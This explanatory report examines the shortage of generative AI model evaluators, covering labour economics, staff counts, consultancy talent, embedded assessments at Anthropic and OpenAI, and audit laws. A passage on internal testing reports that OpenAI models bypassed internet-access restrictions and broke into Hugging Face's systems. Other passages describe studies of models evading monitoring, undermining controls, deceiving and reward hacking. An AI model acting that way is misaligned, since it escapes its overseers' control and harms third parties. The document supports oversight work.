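# The shortage of people who can evaluate generative AI models

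## What kind of work is this, and what counts as a shortage?

Evaluators of generative AI models test what the models can do and how they tend to behave. They look above all for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. AI companies, governments and independent organisations all employ evaluators. Employers in all three groups say they cannot find enough evaluators, but they also turn away many applicants.

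One example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that independently assesses models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news account of Barnes's interview with Business Insider, METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Barnes wanted a team many times that size, and said METR could raise the money for it but was limited by the supply of people. The $503,000 figure matches the top of the salary range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026), a job advert from March.

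One could object that an employer who cannot hire at $503,000 should offer $600,000. Whether this is a good objection depends on what the work demands and what Barnes and others mean by a shortage.

### The work and the people who can do it

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, code, images or actions. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and agents. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a method for scoring the result. For example, an evaluator might give a model fifty computer-security exercises on an isolated network and count how many it completes.

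The count can mislead, because a model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with better instructions, software tools or extra training. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Red-teaming is more open-ended. The tester plays an adversary and searches for harmful or unintended behaviour. In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. The auditor can draw on evaluations, red-teaming, documents and interviews. METR does several of these kinds of work. On its careers page, it mentions measuring what AI systems can do autonomously, studying whether they can evade monitoring, and publishing risk assessments.

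Discussions of a gap in "AI skills" often group together people with different abilities. Many people use generative AI at work, such as lawyers who draft letters with a chatbot. Fewer build products with it, for example by connecting a model to a company's records and making sure the result works. Evaluators of frontier models have to judge what a model might do in untested conditions, and whether a low score reflects a real limit or a badly designed test. Experience building products helps with that, but evaluation is a different skill.

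Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) point out in *Occupational Labor Shortages* that one branch of an occupation can be short of workers while another has a surplus. US labour statistics put all computer programmers in one category, but an employer who needs an HTML programmer cannot fill the job with a COBOL specialist. Similarly, a large number of people with generative AI on their CVs is weak evidence about the supply of evaluators, because those people may not be reasonable substitutes for one another.

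### What economists mean by a shortage

When pay can move freely, employers who can't find enough engineers should raise it until some employers drop out and some new engineers come in. Barnow and colleagues use "shortage" for a lasting gap, in which employers want more workers than are willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions, and the market closes the gap slowly or not at all. For evaluators, the definition must also include a standard of competence, since an employer who ignored it could fill any post. A shortage of evaluators then means that employers offer more posts at the going pay and standard than there are qualified people willing to fill them. A surplus means that more qualified people are seeking posts at the going pay than there are posts.

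The classic test for a labor shortage is based on pay. In *Demand and Supply*, Blank and Stigler (1957) examined the widespread belief that the United States was short of engineers. They proposed that a shortage exists when the supply of workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at the salaries of the recent past. Employers would then compete for the available workers, and engineers' pay would rise relative to pay elsewhere.

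Blank and Stigler found that the ratio of engineers' salaries to the average earnings of full-time employees fell by 32.1% between 1929 and 1954. The Korean War pushed up engineers' starting salaries by 13% in a single year, but between 1950 and 1956 they rose only slightly more than those of new graduates in all fields, by 51.5% against 49.4%. Blank and Stigler concluded that there was no evidence of a substantial shortage of engineers.

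The same test gives an unclear answer for METR. In an advert from 2024 or earlier, METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000. The top of the March 2026 range was about 38% higher. By September 2026 METR was offering up to $578,583 for a specialist in cyberforensics, according to a critical blog post, *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026). These are different jobs, so the comparison is rough. METR also describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs, so its pay would rise with theirs even if evaluators were no scarcer than other AI researchers. Blank and Stigler's method requires comparing an evaluator's pay with that of an equally able researcher who trains models, which isn't possible from METR's adverts.

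Their inference also relied on competition among employers. No private firm employed more than about 2% of engineers, so none could hold pay down on its own. A field in which a 35-person organisation counts as one of the most influential employers is probably less competitive. A large employer in a small market has a reason to avoid offering new hires more, because it may have to give existing staff the same raise. If a 35-person organisation pays a newcomer $50,000 above its usual rate and then raises everyone else's pay to match, the hire costs it an extra $1.75 million a year on top of the newcomer's salary. Such an employer may complain of unfilled posts even though it has hired as many people as it finds worthwhile at the wage it has chosen.

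Employers' complaints of a shortage deserve some suspicion. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, compared the engineer shortage to the "servant shortage" of the Second World War, when households that could no longer afford servants preferred to say that none were available. They also had the impression, without specific evidence, that the loudest complaints came from firms whose own demand had grown least (the passage is reproduced in the blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*). Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, in *How to Define Labour Shortage*, observe that complaints often come from companies that pay below the market rate.

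METR does not fit that description neatly, given its salaries. But a company can offer shares on top of base salary and METR, as a non-profit, cannot, so its total package might still be worth less.

### Why a shortage can last while pay rises

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, looked at the same market for engineers and scientists and took the complaints more seriously. They described a "dynamic shortage", in which employers keep raising pay but never catch up, because demand has grown again by the time each raise takes effect. Employers need time to notice that they are offering too little and to get a raise approved. Long-term contracts and the time it takes for news of better offers to spread slow the adjustment further.

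Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many connected labour markets at once. For a single market it reduces to a short formula. Call the pay that would match supply to demand the market-clearing wage, and suppose that it rises by *g* dollars a year. Suppose also that actual pay rises by *k* dollars a year for each unfilled post. As long as there are few unfilled posts, pay rises more slowly than the market-clearing wage, so the gap between them widens and more posts go unfilled. More unfilled posts make pay rise faster. The process settles when pay is rising exactly as fast as the market-clearing wage, which happens when *k* times the number of unfilled posts equals *g*. Hence:

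steady shortage = *g* / *k*

As an invented example, suppose the market-clearing wage rises by $40,000 a year and employers raise pay by $400 a year for each unfilled post. The shortage then settles at 40,000 / 400 = 100 posts. If employers reacted twice as fast, raising pay by $800 a year for each unfilled post, it would settle at 50.

To estimate the timing, suppose that each $1,000 increase in pay reduces the number of unfilled posts by 2.5, partly by attracting candidates and partly by discouraging employers from hiring. If the market started in balance, it would have about 63 unfilled posts after one year, 86 after two and 95 after three. In the steady state, pay would trail the market-clearing wage by $40,000. If every employer then raised pay by that amount overnight, the shortage would disappear, but a year later it would be back to about 63 posts because demand would still be growing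 and employers would still be reacting slowly.

If METR alone raised its offer to $600,000, it would benefit largely at the expense of other employers, and even a raise by every employer would ease the shortage only temporarily. For a lasting improvement, pay has to adjust faster or *g* has to be smaller. In the example, a *g* of $40,000 corresponds to demand outgrowing supply by 100 posts a year. A training scheme that added 50 willing and qualified people each year would halve both *g* and the steady shortage.

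Arrow's model also shows a weakness in judging shortages by pay alone. In the long run pay rises by *g* a year whatever the value of *k*, so it can grow equally fast in a market with 10 unfilled posts and one with 100, and only a count of vacancies distinguishes them. Where workers can move between markets, growing demand in one usually raises pay in the others, even if demand there has not grown. Evaluators' pay could therefore rise because frontier developers are hiring people to train models, even if nobody wants more evaluations.

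Vacancies are also hard to interpret. In *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (2013), Barnow, Trutko and Piatak name an increase in the number and length of vacancies as the best sign of a shortage, but admit that no precise line separates a shortage from a tight market. They also look for employers recruiting more widely, improving pay, lowering entry requirements, training more, or turning work down. METR shows some of these signs. Its top rate for researchers was the same in August 2026 as in March, which suggests it was still recruiting on those terms five months later, although an advert that stays open may fill several posts. Barnes also said there was far more work to do than METR could cover.

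### A fixed standard and an unfunded need

The formula treats candidates as interchangeable, so that enough money always attracts another one. That is doubtful for senior evaluators. An undated version of METR's job posting *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed a salary range of $250,000 to $450,000, and METR said it was open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. It wanted people who could judge other researchers' work across a range of problems and catch mistakes early, and it was apparently willing to raise the salary but not to lower that standard.

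If 60 people in the world meet such a standard and employers have 100 posts for them, higher pay can move the 60 between employers, but 40 posts stay empty until more people reach the standard. Money still helps over a longer period by giving people a reason to learn the work and employers a reason to teach it. The direct remedy is supervised experience, and employers can also give less experienced staff the parts of the work that do not need a senior evaluator's judgement.

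They can also lower the standard. The National Academies' *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) lists possible consequences for research in general, including more errors to correct and more need for managers' oversight. In evaluation, an error can be worse than an unfilled post, because a badly run test that finds no problems looks much like evidence that the model has none.

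Sometimes "shortage" means only that society should have more of certain workers than anyone is paying for. Arrow and Capron thought that many people who lamented the lack of engineers meant this, and called it "a shortage of demand" in a passage that Barnow and colleagues quote. It is hard to say how many workers would be enough. In 1988, a US government commission on nursing rejected clinical need as a measure of the nurse shortage because it found no objective way to quantify that need.

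Barnes made both kinds of claim in the same interview. She said that METR could raise money but could not find people, which describes a shortage of people for funded posts. 金融界 also reported her saying that a rational society would spend a larger share of its AI investment on governance, safety evaluation and risk research, which describes a need that nobody had yet funded. Meeting that need takes a budget, or a law that obliges somebody to pay. Without one, training more evaluators would only produce qualified people without jobs. But new money creates new posts, and if budgets grow faster than the supply of evaluators, the dynamic shortage grows too. In the example above, if funding made demand outgrow supply by 200 posts a year instead of 100, the steady shortage would double to 200 posts, unless employers also adjusted pay faster.

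## How many people do this work, and how many more could?

Published counts cover the whole field of AI safety, meaning research and policy work intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Evaluators are one part of that field, so estimating their number requires both the total and the staff lists of organisations that test models.

### The 2025 count of AI safety workers

A researcher's detailed count from September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time worker, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to one full-time job. About 600 did technical work, such as testing models or studying their inner workings, and about 500 did non-technical work, such as policy research and advocacy. The same researcher had counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022.

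The researcher found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and summarises what it finds. The technical list had 70 organisations and the non-technical list had 45. The researcher then looked at each organisation's website, team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made an intuitive guess of how many FTEs it had doing this work. For large companies, the guesses were based mainly on their published research, and were 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

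The researcher also fitted curves to the totals for 2010 to 2025. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. A straight line fitted the non-technical staff numbers better, although their growth picked up around 2023.

The 21% is probably too low, because the researcher assumed that every organisation had always had its 2025 staff. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are counted from 2010, when the company was new, and inflated early totals make later growth look slower. Technical staff doubled in the three years between the 2022 and 2025 counts, which is growth of 26% a year. That could be too high, because the 2025 list included organisations that the 2022 list had missed. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a steeper rise, from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand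 in 2025. It puts the increase at 3,000%, or about 54% a year, but that period includes years when a handful of new recruits could double the field.

### People the count leaves out

The count covers staff at organisations known for AI safety. It omits university researchers who spend half the week testing models and the other half improving them, and people who work on safety full time but describe their subject as language models. Many Chinese institutes are also missing, as are American university programmes with "responsible AI" in their names.

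Some of the figures for listed organisations are too low as well. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, is listed with 10 FTEs, but one of its members put the number at about 18. Other errors inflate the count. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, appeared twice in the original list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25, but one of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

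The count probably misses more people than it counts twice. The 2022 version showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 version shows more than 100 for the same year, which suggests that the earlier count missed some. If the count usually misses researchers until years later, the true technical figure for 2025 might be 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. That correction is probably too large, because part of the increase for 2016 comes from assuming constant staffing.

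A stronger sign comes from BlueDot Impact, which has run AI safety courses since 2021. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 7,000 people have taken part and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten would have taken a BlueDot course. If the real share is between a quarter and a half, the field has 2,000 to 4,000 people. Part of the difference from 1,100 could also come from a looser definition of an AI safety role.

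Other estimates fall in the same range. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* said the figure of 1,100 might be an undercount, because it covered only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. The article estimated that "a few thousand" people were focused on the most important risks from AI that could match humans at most kinds of work. It compared this with one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates but not published them.

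These higher figures are judgements by people who know the field, not counts from a list of organisations that others could check. They also use a broader definition than earlier estimates did. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 FTEs to 400, counting only direct work on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe. The increase from 400 to a few thousand in three years therefore reflects both real growth and a broader definition. For AI safety as a whole, 2,000 to 4,000 people in 2026 seems more likely than 1,100.

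### How many of them evaluate models?

The 2025 count classifies three organisations as specialists in evaluation: the UK AI Security Institute (50 technical FTEs), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19), a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Together they have 100, about a sixth of all the technical FTEs counted.

This is a poor count of evaluators because each organisation gets only one label. Anthropic's 40 FTEs all fall under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety. The count of 100 therefore excludes everyone who tests models at a frontier developer, but it probably includes some people at METR who do not test models. In November 2026, METR's staff page listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff.

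Britain's AI Security Institute has grown most. It is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading models before and after their release. In June 2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams, and funding of £66 million a year. A month earlier, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its entire workforce at roughly 100. The institute's own figure is the better guide to its technical staff, and the newspaper may have left out the other teams. Not all of these technical staff are evaluators, since the institute also researches ways to make models behave as intended and society more resilient to AI.

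Its American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its many duties, including evaluating American and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story, described the centre as "tiny" and reported departures, the lack of a permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

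If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. The 2025 count recorded 10 FTEs at the centre and classed them as governance staff.

The same count lists 50 full-time-equivalent governance staff at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most widely used AI models. It is unclear how many of them test models. The Office also buys outside expertise through a contract with METR to support its methods for assessing whether humans could lose control of an AI system.

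| Organisation | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | more than 100 technical | June 2026 |
| METR | 35 in total | August 2026 |
| METR | 25 technical | November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | 19 FTEs | September 2025 |
| US centre (now CAISSI) | 10 FTEs | September 2025 |
| European AI Office | 50 FTEs, mostly or entirely governance | September 2025 |

In late 2026, roughly 110 to 200 people might be evaluating models outside the companies. This estimate assumes that between half and all of the British institute's technical staff evaluate models, which gives 50 to 100 people. METR adds about 25 and Apollo 15 to 19. The American and European government bodies might add 10 to 40 between them, and smaller non-profits such as Transluce and Palisade Research another 10 to 20.

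The number of evaluators inside the companies is the largest unknown. The 2025 count found 90 technical safety FTEs at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta combined, across all safety work, which was probably too low. As a check on the total, suppose AI safety has 3,000 people, technical staff make up the same share as in the 2025 count, and a sixth of those staff evaluate models. That would give about 270 evaluators. A few hundred worldwide is therefore a reasonable guess, although one frontier developer with a large testing team could change it noticeably.

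### Looking for talent in IT consultancies

Some of the people who could join them are newcomers, including the roughly 2,000 research fellows that AI safety programmes expected to train in 2026. Others may already have the technical skills but use them in other fields. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in IT consultancies, which hire out engineers and other specialists to clients. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, paid for the study.

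Between June and August 2025 the team collected company names from personal contacts, web searches, the business database Crunchbase, and the affiliations of authors at machine-learning conferences. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that appeared to offer machine-learning consultancy. These 403 employed 3,269,000 people, most of them at 20 giant companies such as Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services.

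The team then looked for employees with research-level skill in machine learning, which they defined as the ability to train a model like GPT-2 (an early language model) from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why training has gone wrong, and understand new research papers. An evaluator needs much of this to run experiments, but the definition does not cover choosing what to test or deciding whether a low score reflects a real limit of the model.

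Six automatic classifiers screened the employees' LinkedIn CVs for experts. Three searched for keywords and three were language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. To measure the classifiers' accuracy, two people independently rated 585 CVs, of which 153 belonged to experts. The final estimate for the consultancies was 1,121 experts, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The method detected no experts at 126 of the 403 companies.

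### Can CVs reveal so rare a skill?

When a skill is this rare, even a fairly accurate classifier makes far more false identifications than correct ones. The combined classifier recognised 79% of the real experts in the test set (a sensitivity of 0.79) and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the non-experts (a specificity of 0.926).

If 1,121 of the 3,269,000 employees are experts, the classifier would, at those error rates, accept about 886 of them along with about 242,000 other people. Only one in 274 accepted CVs would belong to an expert. Counting the accepted CVs would therefore overstate the number of experts by a factor of more than 200.

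Schons and colleagues avoided this by estimating the probability that each employee was an expert. They began with an assumed share of experts for companies of each size, known as a prior, and used Bayes' theorem to update it with the classifiers' verdicts. With a single yes-or-no verdict, the update for an accepted CV would be:

odds after acceptance = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

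The last part of the formula comes to about 10.7, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that someone is an expert by about that much. In a company of fewer than 100 people, the prior was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An acceptance raises the odds to about 1.19 to 1, a probability of 54%. In a giant company the prior was 0.1%, and an accepted employee still has only about a 1% chance of being an expert.

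| Employees in the company | Assumed share of experts | Chance that an accepted employee is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10% | 54% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Over 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The full model is more precise: it uses the pattern of all six verdicts, because agreement among several classifiers is stronger evidence than one acceptance, and it allows for language models making mistakes on the same CVs. The team also ran the calculation 1,000 times with resampled CVs and varying priors, which produced the wide interval.

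So the estimate does not consist mainly of false positives, but it depends heavily on the priors. For example, none of the six classifiers accepted any of the 47,000 employees of Supply Solutions in Brazil, one of the companies in the sample. The model still estimated that the company had three experts, because it gave each employee a tiny probability of being one, and those probabilities add up. The least reliable part of the total is the giant companies' contribution, which is 401 of the 1,121 experts, with an interval from 57 to 1,474.

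The method can also undercount badly. When the team checked it on well-known AI companies, they estimated that only nine of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were research-level. They had no language-model verdicts for Anthropic, so they simulated the result for each CV from the keyword counts. They then halved the estimate, because simulated estimates had been too high at companies with real verdicts. The prior for a company of Anthropic's size was 1%, or 20 people. Without the halving, the estimate would have been about 18, so the CV evidence had barely changed it.

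Schons and colleagues attribute the low estimate for OpenAI to the simulated data and to priors designed for consultancies. The priors seem to be the bigger problem. OpenAI had results from all three language models, which accepted between 397 and 845 of its 6,500 people, yet the final estimate was only 96. If the method misses most of the experts at OpenAI, it could also undercount them at a small consultancy with an unusually strong team.

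Another difficulty is that some of the 403 companies are not ordinary consultancies. They include the model developers Cohere and Mistral AI, the Russian technology company Yandex, the chip maker Cerebras, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. These five account for about 213 of the 1,121 experts, and those people can hardly be counted as spare capacity.

The estimate is most reliable for companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, where experts are less rare. These companies employ about 564 of the experts, or about 456 without Cohere, Mistral and Cerebras. It therefore seems plausible that smaller specialist firms employ several hundred experts, and the giant companies may employ hundreds more who are harder to find. Nearly all of them already have jobs, so a client would have to hire their firm or persuade them to leave it.

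### What happened when the firms tried the work

CVs are weak evidence of ability, so the same team gave some firms a practical test. They approached 97 companies about a two-month AI safety project that would begin with a paid three-day trial. More than half of these companies were not among the 403 in the CV study. The team reached 47 and received 20 applications. After rejections and withdrawals, eight firms did the trial in July and August 2025.

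The task was about unlearning, which means trying to remove particular knowledge from a model without damaging its other abilities. Each firm supplied the equivalent of two full-time people. They had to adapt an existing unlearning method so that it removed information in stages, then connect it to software that checks whether further training brings the knowledge back. Two machine-learning researchers scored the results. Technical correctness counted for 40% of the mark and experimental rigour for 25%, and code quality, communication and extra work made up the rest.

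Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation for AI safety work. Two scored between 50% and 70% and received a conditional recommendation, and three received none. AI agents that attempted the same task scored 30% to 40%. Two of the firms did the trial for free, and the others charged $45 to $350 an hour.

The three top scores are good evidence that some consultancies can do demanding technical work on AI safety. The pass rate of five in eight is much less informative. With so few firms, a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90% would fit the result, and these eight had already passed a selection process. No group of academic or AI-company researchers did the task for comparison. The trial also tested only part of an evaluator's job, because the firms were told what to build and did not have to decide what was worth testing.

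The response to the invitations suggests a more cautious estimate of how many people a funder could recruit this way. Five of the 97 companies, or about 5%, received at least a conditional recommendation. At the same rate, the 403 companies in the CV study would yield about 21 firms, or 42 people at two per firm. A larger or longer contract might attract more. Small firms tended to say they lacked the capacity, and large ones had minimum contract sizes.

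Even highly competent firms preferred to have a "vision holder", Schons and colleagues' term for someone, such as a senior AI safety researcher from outside the firm, who specifies the results wanted and takes responsibility for the research direction. Consultancies can therefore supply people to build and run experiments, but they add to the demand for senior researchers. If one senior evaluator could direct two teams of two, those 42 people would need about ten senior evaluators, equal to 40% of METR's technical staff.

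## Who needs evaluators, and how many would the planned audits take?

For years, frontier developers could decide whether and for how long outsiders tested their models. In the second half of 2026, they began to lose some of that freedom, partly by choice. Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators to work in their offices, Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits, and legislators in Massachusetts and Washington proposed stricter ones.

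The number of evaluators needed depends on how extensive the audits are. Annual checks of six companies' records might occupy two specialist evaluators full time, while permanent teams covering every major risk at the same companies could need more than a hundred.

### Tests that developers run or arrange

Developers employ their own evaluators and also bring in outsiders, largely on terms they choose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate" in their safety policies. OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible", which seems to allow for times when no suitable evaluator is free.

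Testing one model can involve several outside teams. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company arranged outside tests of GPT-5 that covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory experiments and hacking, among other things. People who can test for hacking may know little about laboratory biology, so a new area of risk often means another team.

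More capable models also take more work to evaluate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. People have to write and check those tasks, which the next model may also solve.

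Other requests take much less time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A review like this provides a quick second opinion, but it has little chance of finding a problem that the company missed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

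Testing a finished model can come too late. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes using embedded assessors, outside evaluators who have nearly the same access to a company's systems as an employee.

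The first attempts were small. In March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to hand substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. With more evaluators or more time, people could have checked more of the material.

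On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced a larger arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and have access similar to that of the company's risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

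If all six are technical staff, they are almost a quarter of METR's technical team.

Evaluators need to judge evidence as well as run tests. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff had to interpret confidential evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. They then had to justify their conclusions to readers who could not see most of what they had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it.

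OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

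Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the narrower task of reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developer did not intend). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reading models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, so it has to fund their salaries another way. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

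METR is also due to work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will choose its own priorities within that run, and the two have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, it uses scarce specialists without adding much outside scrutiny.

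Critics say OpenAI promised more. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

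Restricted access can also add work. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so a short conversation could lead to days of testing. In September 2026, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

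### Laws and bills that require outside checks

These agreements are all voluntary. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that METR has too few staff to be a real check. Legally requiring audits would give evaluators' employers a reason to hire and train people for work they know is coming, though it would not guarantee that the audits are good.

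Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that the audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and that penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York also regulate frontier developers but do not require audits, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

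Charnock and colleagues cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act and commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the AI Act has also let the European Commission evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Commission needs evaluators for the first of these powers, and its AI Office also relies on METR, so European and American demand falls partly on the same small group.

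Irwin (2026) reported in mid-November, in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, an article for the news site Transformer, that the two chambers of the Massachusetts legislature were negotiating a common text for a stronger proposal, the Mass Wins Act. The act would require an annual compliance audit of each company and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Private or non-profit bodies called independent verification organisations would do this work, with advance access to models and the power to question companies.

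At the federal level there are only proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of how the largest companies monitor and reduce risk. For the largest frontier developers, auditors would judge whether those practices were good enough, as well as whether the companies followed their own rules. Irwin thought the bill unlikely to pass in the current Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a revised version was still not law on 4 December. When Irwin wrote, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer were working on a bill that would also use independent verification organisations, but they had not released its text.

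| Law or proposal | Status | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 | Annual compliance audit |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 | External evaluators for signatories' models; evaluations by the Commission |
| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | In conference in mid-November 2026 | Annual compliance audit, plus risk evaluations about every four months |
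| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Audits of risk practices at the largest companies |
| Jacobs and Beyer's bill | In preparation | Independent verification organisations, with government doing part of the work at first |

### What a deep audit involves

"Audit" can mean a few weeks of testing or years of supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four levels of assurance to make the difference clear. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that designs standards for audits. The cost estimates come from the same paper, which describes them as highly uncertain.

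| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| 2 | At least several months | Also samples of logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
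| 3 | Several years | All models; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

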